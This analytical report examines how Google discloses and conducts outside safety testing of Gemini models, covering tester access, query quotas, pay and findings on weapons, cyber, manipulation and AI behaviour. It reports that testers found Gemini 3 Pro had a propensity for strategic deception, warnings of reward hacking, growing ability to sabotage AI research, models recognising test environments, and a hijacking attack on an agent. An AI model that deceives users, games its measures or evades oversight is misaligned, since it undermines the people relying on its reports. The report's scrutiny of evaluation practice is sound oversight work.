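In the Deep Think card two months later, Google moved the outside results into the chapters on each risk area, beside its own results, which makes the two easier to compare and gaps easier to spot. Google included outside testing under CBRN, cyber and deceptive alignment, but not under machine learning research, which covers the risk that a model could speed up or take over AI development.

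Google's November report on Gemini 3 Pro gives more detail about what the outsiders found than any of its earlier reports. It includes separate outside results on the model's ability to sabotage AI research, manipulation, misalignment, CBRN and cyber. For several areas, Google also states whether the outsiders agreed with its own experts, and it says the outside work confirmed that its current approach to assessing risk is effective.

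Google's report on 3 Pro gives readers less information for judging how much to trust the findings than the June 2025 report did. In June, Google named the version tested, Preview 05-06, but for 3 Pro it mentions only a "similar earlier version". It also refers throughout to "third party evaluator(s)", so readers can't tell whether one organisation or several worked on a risk area. Google does name Panoplia Laboratories, which ran a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with biological laboratory work. But that trial used older models, including 2.5 Pro, and Google presents it separately from the external safety testing of 3 Pro.

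Readers can find some testers' names elsewhere, such as those of the three firms in the Future of Life Institute's index. A tester that Google leaves unnamed in a safety report is therefore not necessarily secret, since Google can name it in a survey answer, a blog post or a statement to a journalist. But readers then have to match a firm named in one place with a finding reported in another, usually without knowing that the two belong together.

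### Reports that Google changed after publication

On 9 April 2025, about two weeks after the release of 2.5 Pro, Fortune (2025) reported that the model still had no model card. Google published one later that month and revised it by 9 May. Google's model cards carry a notice that it may update them, and these revisions make it harder to work out what Google had disclosed on a given day.

Google used the name "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" for one model in April and another in May. According to a footnote in the May card, the earlier model was renamed "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)", and the newer one is "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (05-06)". In the June technical report, Google again called the March version "Preview 03-25". Anyone who reads that outsiders tested "2.5 Pro Preview" therefore has to check the date in the label to tell which version they tested.

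Google also used METR's method to recalculate the scores on a test of machine learning research, and replaced some of its deception results with ones from newer versions of the tests. The research score in the revised table is 0.73, on a scale where 1 matches a good human solution, but the text still puts the model at "roughly 10-30%" of expert performance. These may be different measures, one of typical attempts and the other of the best of many, but Google doesn't explain how they relate.

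*Gemini* was also revised after it was first published in December 2023. In the revised text, Google describes its chatbot as "formerly known as Bard" and discusses Gemini Advanced, which came out later. Google may therefore have written the account of outside testing after it released the first Gemini models. A dated archive of every version would remove most of this uncertainty and would take Google little effort.

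### What the Argon report's headings show

The contents page of Google's safety report on Argon lists "Independent External Safety Testing" four times, once in the general account of Google's approach and once each under CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Each section is less than two full pages long, because the next heading begins on the following page. The headings show that Google reports on outside testing in these areas, but not who did the testing, which version they tested or what they found.

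In the executive summary, which thezvi quotes, Google writes that without safeguards it cannot rule out Argon approaching three important thresholds. One concerns help with cyberattacks, another biological weapons, and the third stealth and situational awareness, which could let a model evade human oversight. The contents page has a heading for outside testing in each of the first two areas. Stealth and situational awareness belong under loss of control, where the part on capability thresholds has headings for threat models, Google's assessments and its conclusions, but none for outside testing.

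This looks like a step back from 3 Pro, for which Google reported outside tests of both deception and sabotage, but Google could describe the same kind of testing in the general section or in its longer assessment of Argon's alignment. The Future of Life Institute also lists loss of control among the areas that Google's outside testers cover. Only the text under the headings could show whether outsiders checked one of Google's most worrying conclusions about Argon.

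These headings don't name governments either, though the section on other third parties may cover them. But in October 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that scientists at the AI Security Institute were evaluating Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* links Argon to the US government's voluntary pre-release access process.

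### What silence can prove

Google states in *Gemini 2.5* that the Flash models had no external safety testing. This is much stronger evidence than silence would be, because Google had an obvious reason to mention any such testing. The statement covers only Google's own external safety testing up to June 2025. Anyone could have tested a Flash model through the public interface after its release, with or without Google's help.

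Google's description of the groups that tested 2.5 Pro mentions civil society and commercial organisations but no government, which is only weak evidence that no government tested the model. Google wrote that the groups "included" these kinds of organisation, which doesn't rule out others. It was also describing a programme of paid testers, so it might have left out a government institute that tested the model under a separate agreement. Fortune reported that Google had given earlier generations of Gemini to the UK institute, although the account of external evaluations in Google's 1.0 report mentions only "independent external groups".

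If Google releases a major model and never mentions outside testing, outsiders most likely had little or no part in it. Companies usually have a reason to mention such testing, because it makes their products look safer, and Google also promised in 2023 to keep publishing key findings. The inference from silence is stronger a few months after release than on release day, when a fuller report may still be on its way.

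California's disclosure rule also changes what readers can infer when a report doesn't mention outside testing. The law now requires Google to disclose outside evaluators for any new frontier model the rule covers. It is less clear whether every new Flash model counts as a frontier model under the rule, and Google's record of outside testing is weakest for Flash releases.

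## Under what conditions did the outside testers work?

Google's paid testers used Gemini with its safety filters switched off but its trained refusals still in place. They had a few weeks, worked under query quotas and chose their own methods. Google then rated the severity of their findings and wrote the public summary, which readers can't compare with the testers' own conclusions. Testing under these conditions can find problems that Google's staff missed, but it is too restricted to show that a dangerous capability is absent.

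Nearly everything known about these terms comes from Google. It described its testing programme in its June 2025 report on the Gemini 2.5 family and later answered questions from the Future of Life Institute. *AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025), published by the institute, lists no response from Google to the July 2025 survey. Google's answers on Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared in the institute's December 2025 index, and its answers on Gemini 3.1 Pro in the July 2026 index. The institute combined these answers with public documents, and its account of its method doesn't mention asking the testers to confirm Google's answers. Neither set of answers covers Gemini 3 Pro or the Gemini 4 models. Government institutes work with Google under separate agreements.

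| Term | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Deepest access | Filters off, trained refusals still in place | Same |
| Longest continuous access | More than three weeks, up to five | More than two weeks, up to three |
| Query quotas | Higher than the public's, but capped | Same |
| Logging by Google | None, but testers share data where agreed | Same |
| Pay | Yes, for the testers' time | Yes, and not conditional on their conclusions |
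| Independence checks | Not described | Vetting of governance and commercial ties |
| Choice of method | The testers | Not described |
| Severity ratings | Google | Not described |
| Published account | Google's own summary, with Google having the final say | Same |

Google explained the quotas, the logging and the publication terms in almost the same words in both years. This suggests that they are standing terms of the programme, though someone may have copied the old answers without rechecking them.

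### How refusals can hide a capability

In both surveys, the institute asked what the deepest access was that any of the listed testers had received. Google chose the interface with safety filters disabled, so none of them had a helpful-only model. It explained that testers got the model without the inference-time safeguards "relevant to their specific domain". A cyber tester would therefore have had the cyber filters off, but the biology filters may have stayed on, which could interfere with a test that combined the two domains.

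For 2.5 Pro, the testers' access may have been little better than what any software developer could get. Google said in June 2025 that the testers used AI Studio, its public platform for developers, and could turn the filters down or off "in line with what is available on AI Studio". The survey answer could mean that Google also removed filters that the public can't switch off, but this is unclear from the two descriptions. If Google didn't remove those filters, the paid testers' main advantages over an ordinary customer were larger quotas, a fee and access to Google's experts to discuss the work.

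Low scores are hard to interpret when the model's refusals are left in place. For example, if a tester asks Gemini 100 technical questions about pathogens, it might refuse 60 and answer 30 of the other 40 correctly. Without the refusals, its score could be anywhere from 30, which would be reassuring, to 90, which would be alarming.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should report tests from both before and after they add safety measures. The researchers didn't have a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro without safeguards, so they measured the model's knowledge with chemistry questions that were harmless enough not to trigger the filters. Then they rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. Gemini got 45% of the questions right and complied with fewer than 15% of the dangerous requests.

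Google's testers could use the same workaround of substituting harmless questions for dangerous ones when testing factual knowledge. It is much harder to find a harmless substitute for planning a whole attack and fixing problems along the way, which is where a capable model might help a novice most. Bowen and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept, not a formal safety evaluation.

There is a reasonable case for testing with the refusals on, because Google doesn't release Gemini's weights. A malicious user will face the refusals too, and a good tester can try to get around them. But a tester's failure to do so in three weeks is weak evidence that nobody will manage it in a year. The UK AI Security Institute found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested, so it would be unwise to assume the refusals will keep working.

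Seeing the model's reasoning would also help testers interpret refusals. The group that tested 2.5 Pro on radiological and nuclear risks looked at its thought summaries, which are condensed versions of its reasoning. Google did not say in that account or in its survey answers whether any tester saw the full reasoning.

### The length of the tests

Outside testers' longest continuous access was two to three weeks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, down from three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google chose both answers from a list of ranges, so the drop could be anywhere from a day to almost three weeks.

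Three weeks is 15 working days, so even the longest test of 3.1 Pro fell short of the 20 working days considered appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's code of practice. The longest test of 2.5 Pro may or may not have reached 20 working days.

Google's figures also give only the longest time any tester had, so others may have had less. Google said in June 2025 that some groups worked on 2.5 Pro full-time and others part-time. When Charnock and colleagues discuss time frames, they assume constant staffing, so that longer access means more expert hours. With part-time testers, the number of weeks could make a test look more thorough than it was.

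Google would probably defend the shorter test of 3.1 Pro by saying that the model was an update. It told the institute that it considers Gemini 3 Pro its last "new" flagship under the Frontier Safety Framework. A smaller change does need less testing if the earlier tests were thorough. But the outside testers had used an earlier version of 3 Pro, and Google hasn't disclosed how long they had with it.

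It is also unclear how much of the testing time came before release. Google wrote that the testers of 2.5 Pro began before deployment, gave interim findings before the launch and continued afterwards. The Future of Life Institute had asked only about testing before deployment, but Google's "more than three weeks" may include some of the later work. A decision to release a model can draw only on the findings available by then, which for a three-week test might be those from the first ten days. For 3.1 Pro, Google gave the length of the testing without explaining when it took place relative to the launch. The institute also records Google's timeline as "not specified", so readers don't know whether outside testers had finished before Google's own staff began using the model widely. This matters for risks such as sabotage, which a model could carry out inside the company before any customer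 has used it.

The institute asked each company whether the version it released was the same one that went through its final round of framework evaluations. Google answered that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to 3.1 Pro between the two. It ticked the option for companies that describe all such changes in the model's documentation, but added that the 3.1 Pro model card did not mention them. It justified the tick by pointing to its fuller report on 3 Pro. The correct option for 3.1 Pro was the one for changes that the documentation doesn't describe.

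The question concerned Google's own evaluations, so the outside testers may have had that version or an even earlier one. Minor fine-tuning can change how often a model refuses, so a tester who measured refusals would want to repeat at least part of the test.

### Query quotas and rare failures

The outside testers had higher quotas than ordinary customers, but Google still capped them. Google said it set the quotas to suit each tester's needs, often depending on what was technically feasible. This is plausible, since a company may not have much computing capacity set aside for a model it hasn't launched. But Google didn't say what the quotas were, which makes it hard to judge how much it means when a tester found no problems.

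Suppose each attempt has the same chance, p, of producing a failure, such as a useful answer to a request that Gemini should refuse. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For large n, this bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

A tester who makes 300 attempts and sees no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate above about 1%. After 30,000 attempts without a failure, the bound is 0.01%. Both testers would report that they found nothing, but the difference matters to anyone willing to keep trying. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of causing at least one failure if the failure rate is 1%, compared with about 1% if the rate is 0.01%.

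Quotas restrict some tests much more than others. A question about chemistry may take one query, but a simulated attack on a computer network might take 200, as the model runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. At that rate, 30,000 queries allow only 150 attacks, and even if none of them reveals a failure, the true failure rate could still be 2%. If a daily limit holds a tester to 1,000 queries, sending 30,000 takes 30 days, which is longer than any outside tester had with 3.1 Pro.

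The same problem affects searches for rare successes. If Gemini solves a hacking challenge in 5% of attempts, a tester limited to ten attempts has a 40% chance of seeing a success. With 50 attempts, the most that Google's own staff used on such challenges, the chance is 92%. An outside tester with a small quota could therefore honestly report that the model is less capable than Google's staff found it to be.

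The 3/n rule gives a best case because it assumes that the tester's attempts resemble those of attackers. Attackers look for a weak spot and then keep attacking it rather than choosing prompts at random, so a skilled tester may learn more from 300 well-chosen attempts than from 30,000 routine ones. A large quota is most useful to a tester who also has time to find out which prompts are worth repeating.

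At least one group seems to have had ample query access, since it sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts. Google could publish the number of prompts and failures beside every outside result without revealing the prompts themselves. It could also give testers log-probabilities, which are the model's own figures for how likely it is to produce each next word or part of a word. Charnock and colleagues explain that testers can use these to estimate directly how a model tends to behave, without relying only on repeated sampling, but a tester might also use them to work out details of the model's design.

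### Who keeps the test data

Google said in both surveys that it neither logs nor retains outside testers' inputs or the model's replies. Its stated reason was to protect the testers' intellectual property. This is one of the better terms, because a developer that could read testers' questions during the test could adjust the model to pass them, which would make the result worthless. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the EU code bars signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' express permission.

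The protection doesn't necessarily last beyond the test. Google added that testers share prompts and responses "where agreed", and it said in June 2025 that the groups testing 2.5 Pro had given it their raw data along with their findings. Google needs this material to fix problems and check the testers' claims. But a tester that hands over all its questions can't reuse them as a fresh test of the next Gemini model. Testers could avoid this by holding some questions back, but Google hasn't disclosed whether its contracts allow them to.

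The lack of logs also weakens security. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for evaluators to work inside AI companies, recommends logging and automatic detection of unusual activity as ways to catch evaluators who misuse their access or go beyond what the two sides agreed. Google has given up some of that protection to keep the tests confidential. Recording who connected, when, and how many queries they sent would restore part of it without exposing the questions.

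### Pay and the choice of testers

Google pays the testers for their time. It told the institute in 2026 that it has measures to ensure that the payments are "in no way conditional" on the testers' conclusions. It also said it vets each tester's independence, including its governance and its commercial dependence on others.

An unconditional fee is normal, and without one only governments, charities and wealthy volunteers could do the work. According to the Future of Life Institute, Illinois's new law on safety audits likewise lets a developer pay its auditor but not tie the payment to the outcome, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Google's stated terms on pay are consistent with this rule.

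Even a firm paid an unconditional fee has an interest in winning the next contract. Google named the same three firms, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, in both surveys. Repeat work helps because a firm that already knows the Gemini models will waste less of a short test, but it also gives these firms future business to lose. A firm with many other clients would feel this pressure less.

Google's vetting is supposed to deal with this, but outsiders can see only that it exists. In 2026 the institute asked companies to describe the independence of each organisation they had listed. Google gave one general description for all its testers. It did not disclose what share of any firm's income came from Google, or whether its vetting had ever led it to reject a firm.

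### Who decides what the findings mean

The institute judges testers' independence by their institutional ties, freedom to choose methods, control over access and freedom to publish. Google's programme does best on the choice of methods. Google said it told the groups testing 2.5 Pro to develop their own methods, separately from its internal evaluations. Some probed the model by hand and described what they saw, while others built automated tests and reported numbers. The groups also looked at threats to democracy and at radicalisation. Google had no closely matching tests of its own for these, so outside testing is most likely to be useful there.

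The testers' free choice makes their results hard to compare. If one group uses a new method on each model, a change in its findings may come from the method rather than the model. It would help to know what Google tells the testers about its own results, but the institute didn't ask. As a minimum that would take little effort, Charnock and colleagues suggest that the developer answer yes or no when a tester asks, for example, whether any internal results conflict with the tester's own. Testers would then learn of a serious gap in their work without seeing the internal reports.

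The testers of 2.5 Pro wrote their reports independently of Google. Google's experts then reviewed the transcripts, using the company's harm frameworks and safety policies to rate how severe the outputs were and note whether any crossed a critical capability level. They passed the findings to the teams that build the models and set product policy, and reported them through Google's governance process.

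It makes sense for Google to apply its own thresholds, because it wrote them and can use one scale for every group's results. But this also lets Google decide the outcome of a process meant to check its judgement. A tester might think Gemini supplied a step a novice would have missed, while Google's expert thinks the same information is in any textbook. Either could be right, but if Google publishes only its own rating, nobody outside will learn that they disagreed.

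Google also said that it has "the final say" over what goes into its model cards and technical reports. The institute had listed possible arrangements for publishing test findings, including two under which testers could publish for themselves, either freely after release or after the company had reviewed the text. Google ticked only the one under which the company writes its own summary of the key findings, though this doesn't prove that its contracts forbid testers to publish.

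An accurate summary can still leave out what readers most need to know. Suppose a tester writes, "We found no serious help with weapons, but the model refused most of our questions and we ran out of time." Google could accurately summarise this as "external testers found no serious help with weapons", which would leave readers far more confident than the tester was. There is no evidence that Google has done this, but readers would have no way of noticing if it had.

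Google could fix much of this with little effort. It could let each tester approve the summary of its own work, or print a short statement in the tester's words. Illinois goes further for its audits and will require developers to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's full report as well as a summary. Google told the institute in 2025 that it planned to share more about its approach to external testing. Its 2026 answers contain new information on pay and independence but no longer mention that plan.

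### Google's reasons for the limits

Google has given few direct reasons for these terms. It cited technical feasibility for the quotas, and said it publishes summaries "appropriate for the risks being evaluated". When it described its policy on alerting governments to dangerous models, it mentioned confidentiality, security and proprietary information. It did not explain in either survey why its testers don't get a helpful-only model. Charnock and colleagues list general drawbacks of outside testing that suggest some likely reasons.

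Security is a strong reason to withhold the weights from testers but a weaker reason to withhold a helpful-only model, because testers of such a model see only text and the weights stay on Google's servers. A dishonest tester, or someone with a stolen login, could still use the model for a real attack, but supervision and expiring accounts would reduce that risk. OpenAI and Meta both told the institute in 2026 that they had given testers a helpful-only or base model, so large developers can apparently accept the risk.

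The danger of spreading hazardous information justifies withholding some material, such as a transcript in which Gemini corrects a nerve agent recipe, but Google leaves out much more than that. The UK AI Security Institute describes a post in which its Canadian counterpart argues for "maximum transparency". Under this approach, evaluators would clearly state a test's purpose and method and withhold only sensitive details, such as datasets on weapons and working jailbreaks. By that standard, Google could safely publish the tester's name and conclusion, the model version, the length of the test and the number of attempts.

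Commercial secrecy is a good reason to protect a model's architecture and training data, but a poor reason to withhold an outsider's view of whether the model is dangerous. As Fortune quotes them, the Seoul commitments exempt commercial details only where disclosure would reveal them "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". To justify leaving its testers' names out of a safety report under that exception, Google would have to argue that publishing the names, which it has already given to the institute, would do such disproportionate harm.

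Staff time is a serious constraint. Someone at Google has to set up the accounts, answer questions and read the results, and a faster release schedule leaves less time for each model. Charnock and colleagues recommend a dedicated contact person and standard terms, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate new terms each time. This would help with the routine work, but it wouldn't give testers more days with the model.

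### How the terms compare with published standards

The EU code requires companies to give outside evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. According to the Future of Life Institute, the code's examples of access include the model's internal activations, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safety measures. Google's testers didn't have a helpful-only model, which is the clearest example of a version with few safety measures. Since the code lists these only as examples, leaving one out doesn't by itself break the code.

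Charnock and colleagues have tried to translate the code's general wording into specific levels of access. They think black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. For a release with a significant jump in capability, they suggest grey-box access, such as the ability to fine-tune the model, and substantial information about it. This is their own interpretation, and regulators may disagree. If they are right, Google's terms are defensible for 3.1 Pro but too weak for 2.5 Pro. Google chooses models for outside testing largely because they show the biggest jumps in capability, so most of the models it sends to outside testers would require deeper access than it gives.

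A second standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the characteristic being tested. Tying access to the characteristic is sensible because the same access can be enough for one claim and too little for another. Access with filters off is enough to show that Gemini can be prompted to give harmful answers, since one good example proves it, but not to show that Gemini couldn't give them.

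The Frontier Model Forum, a trade body to which Google belongs, says in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments may confirm a company's safety claims, add independent methods and supplement its expertise. Google's terms serve fairly well to add methods and expertise, because it hires specialists and lets them work in their own way. The terms do much less to confirm Google's claims, because its testers have shallower access than confirmation would need and don't control what the public reads.

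*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets the most demanding standard. It proposes that embedded evaluators agree their rights of access before the work begins, and see as much as the company's senior staff doing similar risk assessments. Few companies would offer that for a two-week test of an updated model, and the proposal acknowledges that it may be hard to foresee everything an evaluator will need. Agreeing on access in advance still helps in a short test, because it prevents a developer from narrowing the work once the results start to look bad. Google has said it adjusts query quotas to each tester's needs, which implies some negotiation. It hasn't published its contracts, so outsiders don't know what a tester can insist on if Google refuses a request halfway through.

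## What did the outside testers find, and did it change a release?

Google's outside testers found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro gave accurate technical help with dangerous weapons, but usually not in enough detail for a novice to act on. Their most worrying published finding was that 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception" in some circumstances. Google doesn't attribute any delay, restriction or change in either release to an outside finding.

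The evidence comes mainly from *Gemini 2.5* and Google's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro. Outsiders tested a version of 2.5 Pro that came between the model's first public release and its commercial release. Google received at least some of the results on 3 Pro before it decided to release the model.

| Risk area | Finding on 2.5 Pro | Finding on 3 Pro | Figures published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Accurate, but steps too broad for an attacker | Saves trained users time; little use to others | None |
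| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Accurate, but not detailed enough to act on | "Moderate" potential for misuse | A rating on a four-step scale, for 3 Pro |
| Cyber | Capable, and much better than 1.5 Pro | Faster than people at some simple tasks, weaker on hard ones | None |
| Deception | Scheming ability similar to other models | Substantial propensity in limited circumstances | None |
| Sabotage of AI research | No separate result | More able than earlier Gemini models, but inconsistent | None |
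| Extremism and threats to democracy | No result | Low rate of overtly harmful answers | About 75,000 prompts, but no rate |

Google disclosed less about its tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the company gave only a quick summary of its severe-risk tests. The model had reached several alert thresholds, which are early warnings set below the critical capability levels, but 3 Pro had already reached all of them.

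### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

An outside group tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on chemical and biological weapons using a red team of specialists in fields such as biology, chemistry and logistics. The specialists played malicious actors with a mission, a deadline and limited resources, and questioned Gemini to build a plan. Graders judged whether the plan was scientifically and logistically feasible. This tests more than a quiz would, because a plan can fail for practical reasons even when the science is right. But the players were experts, so the exercise is a better guide to how much Gemini helps a skilled team than to how much it helps a novice.

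The testers found that Gemini gave detailed and often accurate help in some scenarios, including with experiments and problem-solving, but that the steps it gave were too broad to enable an attacker. Google did not publish the grades or the number of scenarios.

The testers of 3 Pro also used scenarios. They concluded that the model might save technically trained users time, but that it was little help, and sometimes a hindrance, to people with less training. The second finding would be reassuring if the testers had watched untrained people try to follow Gemini's advice. Google doesn't say whether they did or whether experts only imagined how a beginner would cope, which would be weaker evidence.

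For radiological and nuclear risks, the group testing 2.5 Pro asked single questions about every stage of an attack, then held longer conversations on the most dangerous topics. It rated the answers for accuracy and usefulness to an attacker, but did not measure how much they added to what was available from other sources. The testers of 3 Pro rated its potential for misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four levels. Google doesn't explain what would have led to a rating of "significant".

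Google calls the outside results on 3 Pro consistent with its own. Both sides thought the model offered little extra help, but for different reasons. The outside testers found the radiological and nuclear answers too incomplete, and not actionable enough, to help much. Google's red team found the nuclear answers "generally accurate and actionable" but hardly new compared with what is on the web. If missing detail limits the danger, a more capable future model could remove that limit, but it may change less if the information is already public.

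### The wet-lab trial

Readers can learn much more from an outside study published in full. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices did wet-lab work, meaning physical experiments with biological materials. One group could use AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other had only the internet. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

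Based on the participant numbers in the paper, these percentages correspond to four of the 77 people in the AI group and five of the 76 in the internet group. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about ten percentage points in favour of the internet group to about seven in favour of the AI group. The trial is therefore good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it doesn't rule out that they doubled a small chance of success.

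Nearly everyone in both groups failed to finish, so the main result also can't show whether AI got people closer to finishing. Readers of a full paper can look for results on the individual steps, check who counted as a novice, and ask whether the researchers chose their main measure before seeing the data. They can also consider who funded the trial, which was coordinated and partly paid for by the Frontier Model Forum, a group that includes Google. Readers can't do any of this with only a summary sentence such as "minimal and sometimes negative utility".

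The UK AI Security Institute found in paper-based tests that AI helps novices write feasible virus protocols. That is consistent with the trial's result, because someone can write a good protocol and still contaminate the cells.

The trial tested 2.5 Pro after its release, but it informed a later release decision because Google considered the preliminary results when it assessed 3 Pro. Google acknowledged that the results concerned an older Gemini model and called them a useful signal about how AI advice translates into physical work. Google's view is reasonable, though a result for one model becomes less reassuring as its successors improve.

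### Cyberattacks

The outside testers of 2.5 Pro built simulated company networks with realistic vulnerabilities, incomplete information and active defences. They wanted to test whether Gemini would make attackers more skilled, and whether it would speed up their repetitive work so that they could attack more targets. The second question is easy to neglect because a model can increase the number of attacks without giving attackers any new knowledge.

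The outside testers concluded that 2.5 Pro was capable at cybersecurity tasks and markedly better than 1.5 Pro. That improvement is unsurprising, since 1.5 Pro first appeared in February 2024, and a comparison with 2.0 Pro would have been more informative. Google doesn't report how many simulated attacks succeeded. It describes outside tests of indirect prompt injection, including tests of which subject areas made Gemini easiest to hijack, but doesn't give the results.

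The testers found that 3 Pro was faster than people at some tasks, such as basic reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished form) and using tools with clear instructions. It did better on easy tasks than on hard ones. Google found this consistent with its own results, as almost any developer would, because nearly every model does better on easy tasks.

The comparison would have been more useful with numbers. In Google's own tests, 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges that each covered a single skill, but none of 13 newer challenges that required a complete attack. Google's judgement that the model was below the critical level depended heavily on those 13 failures. The outside group could have supported or undermined that judgement by reporting how often Gemini completed an entire attack in the group's own tests.

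### Deception and sabotage

An outside group tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro would deceive users or developers about what it had done, whether it could reason about scheming, and whether it could sabotage other language models. The group thought Gemini's scheming ability was similar to that of other models it had evaluated, which Google doesn't name. It judged that Gemini wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe when it schemed, but warned of reward hacking, where a model meets the measure of success without doing the real task.

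The testers' finding for Gemini 3 Pro was more worrying, as it showed a "substantial propensity" for deception in situations where deception could give it an advantage. Google's experts accepted that such behaviour might occasionally affect users who give the model real tasks. They considered severe harm very unlikely because 3 Pro was poor at avoiding detection and at understanding its own situation. In Google's tests, it had solved one of four stealth challenges and three of 11 on situational awareness.

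Google's argument works fairly well for elaborate plots, because a clumsy deceiver will probably be caught, but less well for small lies. An AI agent that claims to have checked 200 invoices when it checked 20 needs little stealth to fool a busy user. To judge how serious this is, readers would need to know what the "limited circumstances" were and how often Gemini lied in them.

Google also found transcripts from its own tests in which 3 Pro recognised that it was in an artificial environment. The same may have happened in the outside tests, which would make the result harder to interpret. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual, or it might treat deception as part of the exercise. Google looked for deliberate underperformance in its own tests and found none.

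In a separate set of tests, outside testers found 3 Pro more able to sabotage AI research than earlier Gemini models, though it did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage with many steps. They thought it unlikely that the model could cause a catastrophe this way while Google's staff used it internally, and Google's experts agreed. The increase in ability matters as much as this conclusion, because one would expect several such increases before a model becomes dangerous.

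### Manipulation and wider social harms

Under harmful manipulation, Google reports one large outside test, which used 75,000 prompts on extremism and threats to democracy. The testers used an automated classifier, validated by subject experts, and found a low rate of overtly harmful answers. A "low" rate could mean about eight harmful answers (0.01%) or 750 (1%). Readers would need to know the exact rate and how many harmful answers the classifier missed, especially since subtle propaganda may not be "overtly" harmful.

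This test has little bearing on Google's critical capability level for manipulation, which concerns a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The testers measured whether Gemini would produce harmful material, not whether the material would persuade anyone. Google studied persuasion separately in an experiment with 610 people.

Outside testers had examined similar social harms in 2.5 Pro, checking whether the model recognised harmful requests and how far it complied with them. Google had no matching tests of its own, so the outside testers' work was the best evidence available. Google published none of the results and wrote only that it had passed the findings to the relevant teams for monitoring and mitigation "where necessary".

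### Do the testers agree with Google's summaries?

Google reports that the outside results on Gemini 3 Pro matched its own for weapons, cyber and sabotage. Agreement between teams that use different methods makes both results more credible. But Google both summarized the outside results and judged that they matched, and it didn't name the testers who could confirm this. Apollo Research may have done the work on deception, but this is a guess.

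A comment about Gemini 3 on thezvi's blog suggests that named testers could confirm on release day that Google has the basic facts right and that they have no grave concerns, even if their full reports take longer. This would not delay the release and would expose any seriously misleading summary.

Government testers also publish findings, but a general report may not help readers assess Gemini. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises two years of the institute's tests and reports that protection varies between companies. Its headline figures combine or anonymise the companies' models, so they don't show where Google falls in that range.

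### Did any finding change a release?

Google says it used outside findings to learn "if and where mitigations were needed" in 2.5 Pro, and that they "informed" its judgement of 3 Pro. Both phrases could apply whether Google postponed a launch or changed nothing. To trace a change to the testing, readers need to know what the testers found, what Google then did differently, and what evidence links the two.

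OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) comes closer to this. It describes two vulnerabilities that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says its work with CAISI and UK AISI led to stronger safeguards. CAISI had early access but attacked the released system, so these findings didn't change the launch. The example does show that a company can disclose a specific flaw and who found it.

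When 2.5 Pro crossed an alert threshold for cyberattacks in Google's own evaluations, the company announced more frequent testing and faster work on mitigations. The outside cyber testers had also found the model capable, but Google attributes its response to the internal result.

Google concluded that the outside work on 3 Pro confirmed its current approach, which implies that the findings gave it no reason to change course. That may have been right, though the deception result seems to deserve at least a named follow-up.

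Outside testing may have changed how Google tests. In June 2025, Google relied on outside testers for open-ended assessment of chemical risks and wrote that their findings help it identify gaps in its own methods. By November, its internal red-teaming covered chemistry too. The timing is consistent with outside influence, but Google could have planned the addition anyway. Either way, the change affected later evaluations rather than a release.

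Outside findings may have had effects Google never disclosed. For example, a company may fix a jailbreak before launch and have good security reasons not to describe it. According to PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline from a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, the original model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, dated 16 April 2025, did not mention external testing, and Google added a reference to outside testers on 28 April. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, external parties help "inform and guide" the company's approach, which is an advisory role with no power to stop a launch.

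Gemini 4 Argon is the best candidate for a release that outside testing restricted. Google limited it to trusted cyber defenders for almost two weeks. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reported that wider release would have to wait until testing with US agencies and trusted partners was over. But Google itself said, in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, that it was taking part in the government's voluntary process "while we gradually expand access", which doesn't commit it to waiting for the results.

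Google identified safeguards to strengthen before the wider release. Hindustan Times lists protection against misuse and prompt injection, monitoring for misalignment, and more secure sandboxes, the closed environments in which AI agents run. But Google did not link any of these to an outside finding, and Argon's hacking ability gave it a separate reason for caution. The delay therefore suggests that Google will hold back a model it considers risky, but it is only weak evidence that outside testers persuaded Google to do so.

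The Indian Express reported that the UK AI Security Institute was still evaluating Argon on 12 October, the day before the wider release, and that the minister who confirmed this gave no results. Any findings after the release would come too late to delay it, but could still lead Google to change Argon's safeguards or withdraw the model.

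## Did the UK institute get Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release?

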